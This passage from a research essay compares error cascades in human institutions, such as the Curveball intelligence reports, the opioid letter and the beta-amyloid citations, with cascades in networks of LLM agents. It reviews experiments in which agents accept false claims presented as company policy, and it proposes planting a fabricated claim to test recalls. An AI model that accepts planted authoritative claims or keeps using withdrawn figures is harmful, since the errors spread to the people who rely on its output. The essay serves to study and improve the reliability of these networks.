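In both kinds of network, caveats disappear each time a claim is passed on. Later authors cited the opioid letter without mentioning its hospital setting, and Singh and Pawar's writer agent dropped figures and their context when it condensed an analysis.

Reports with a common source also mislead both agent networks and human organisations. Curveball's hundred reports are an extreme version of Bara's repeated readings of one memo. In the beta-amyloid literature, as in Bara's experiment, readers could have found the common source, but only by following the citations back instead of counting the papers that agreed.

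People and agents then treat agreement as a reason to stop checking. The CIA division chief assumed that others had separate evidence, and the summariser in Li and colleagues' parallel layout became more confident than the agents it summarised. This can happen without carelessness, because members of a network cannot tell whether others have checked a claim or just assumed that someone else did.

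### Where the comparison breaks down

Copies of one model probably share errors more closely than colleagues do, since one model's repeated answers to the Fermi problems were strongly correlated, but few studies have tested people and models on the same questions. The Iraq estimate shows that people in separate agencies can also reach much the same wrong conclusions, although analysts at the State Department, the Energy Department and the Air Force dissented on some points and were closer to the truth. A network that uses one model in every role may have no dissenters.

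Agents also work much faster. The agencies took almost three years to turn Curveball's first reports into a firm judgement, and the opioid letter circulated for 37 years before the journal added its warning. Xie and colleagues' networks finished entire jobs in a few minutes. New public evidence can break a human cascade, but an agent network may act on a mistake before such evidence arrives. The network can also redo the work quickly, unless it has done something it can't undo.

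Careers and rank affect agents differently than they affect people. An agent can't lose its job for "causing waves", and deference to a teammate did not appear to explain the errors in Gong and colleagues' experiment. But claimed authority still influences agents, as Xie and colleagues found when they presented false claims as company policy. The hidden-profile results suggest that removing career pressure doesn't by itself make a group use what its members know.

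The clearest advantage of agent networks is that designers can record and repeat the agents' exchanges. The commissioners had to reconstruct a crucial December 2002 meeting about Curveball from conflicting memories and a few emails. Greenberg could change the citations in a simulation, but could not make researchers write their papers again. With agents, an investigator can remove one source and rerun everything that followed, if the designer saved the prompts and the same model version is still available.

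### Which human remedies have been tested on agents

Several remedies for human cascades have close counterparts in agent experiments, but others remain analogies. In 2001, for example, Angela Hung and Charles Plott repeated the urn game but paid everyone based on whether the majority was right. People then relied more on their own draws, which gave the group more information. For citations, *Micropublications* proposes a format that would let readers trace any claim to the data and methods behind it.

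| Remedy | Result with people | Closest result with agents |
|---|---|---|
| State confidence and source quality | US analysts applied confidence levels inconsistently | The same stated confidence meant different things for different models (Zheng and Zhang) |
| Point out shared sources | Large improvement in Enke and Zimmermann's experiment | A strict rule helped some weaker models and harmed the strongest (Shao and colleagues) |
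| Trace claims to their origin | Proposed for scientific papers | 84% to 91% of results were usable and free of the error, compared with 6% for self-review (Xie and colleagues) |
| Appoint a critic | The WMD Commission considered it incomplete | An auditor that compared reasoning gained about 3 points over voting (Yang and colleagues) |
| Give everyone the original data | Reduces the bullwhip effect in theory | One agent with all the facts nearly always chose correctly (Anthropic) |
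| Recall a discredited report | Agencies failed to do it before the Iraq war | Analogy only |
| Reward the group's accuracy | People relied more on their own draws | Analogy only |

The results for tracing claims are the most encouraging, but Xie and colleagues' program had a prepared knowledge base to check claims against. Intelligence analysts assessing Iraq had no such resource, and many agent networks won't have one either. The results for critics are mixed. The verifier in Becker, Wahle and colleagues' debates never raised accuracy when it spoke just before the vote, which fits the commissioners' view that it is too late to challenge a judgement once it is finished.

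When Metales and colleagues told Gemini 2.5 Pro that several news reports came from one story, the model overcorrected. Enke and Zimmermann's participants did not face this risk because their reports, unlike the news reports, had a known structure that made the right correction clear. Removing the duplicates before giving Gemini the reports worked better, and an organisation could do the same for its human readers.

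Recalling a claim deserves its own test because recall failed so badly in the Iraq case. A designer can plant a false claim, let the agents build several conclusions on it, and then announce that the source was a fabricator. In some runs the announcement goes only to agents that received the original report, and in others to every agent that used anything derived from it. The designer measures how well the recall worked by changing the planted claim and counting how many final conclusions still change. An agent may acknowledge the recall but keep a budget that depends on the withdrawn figure, just as analysts went on using a report months after the notice that its source was a fabricator.
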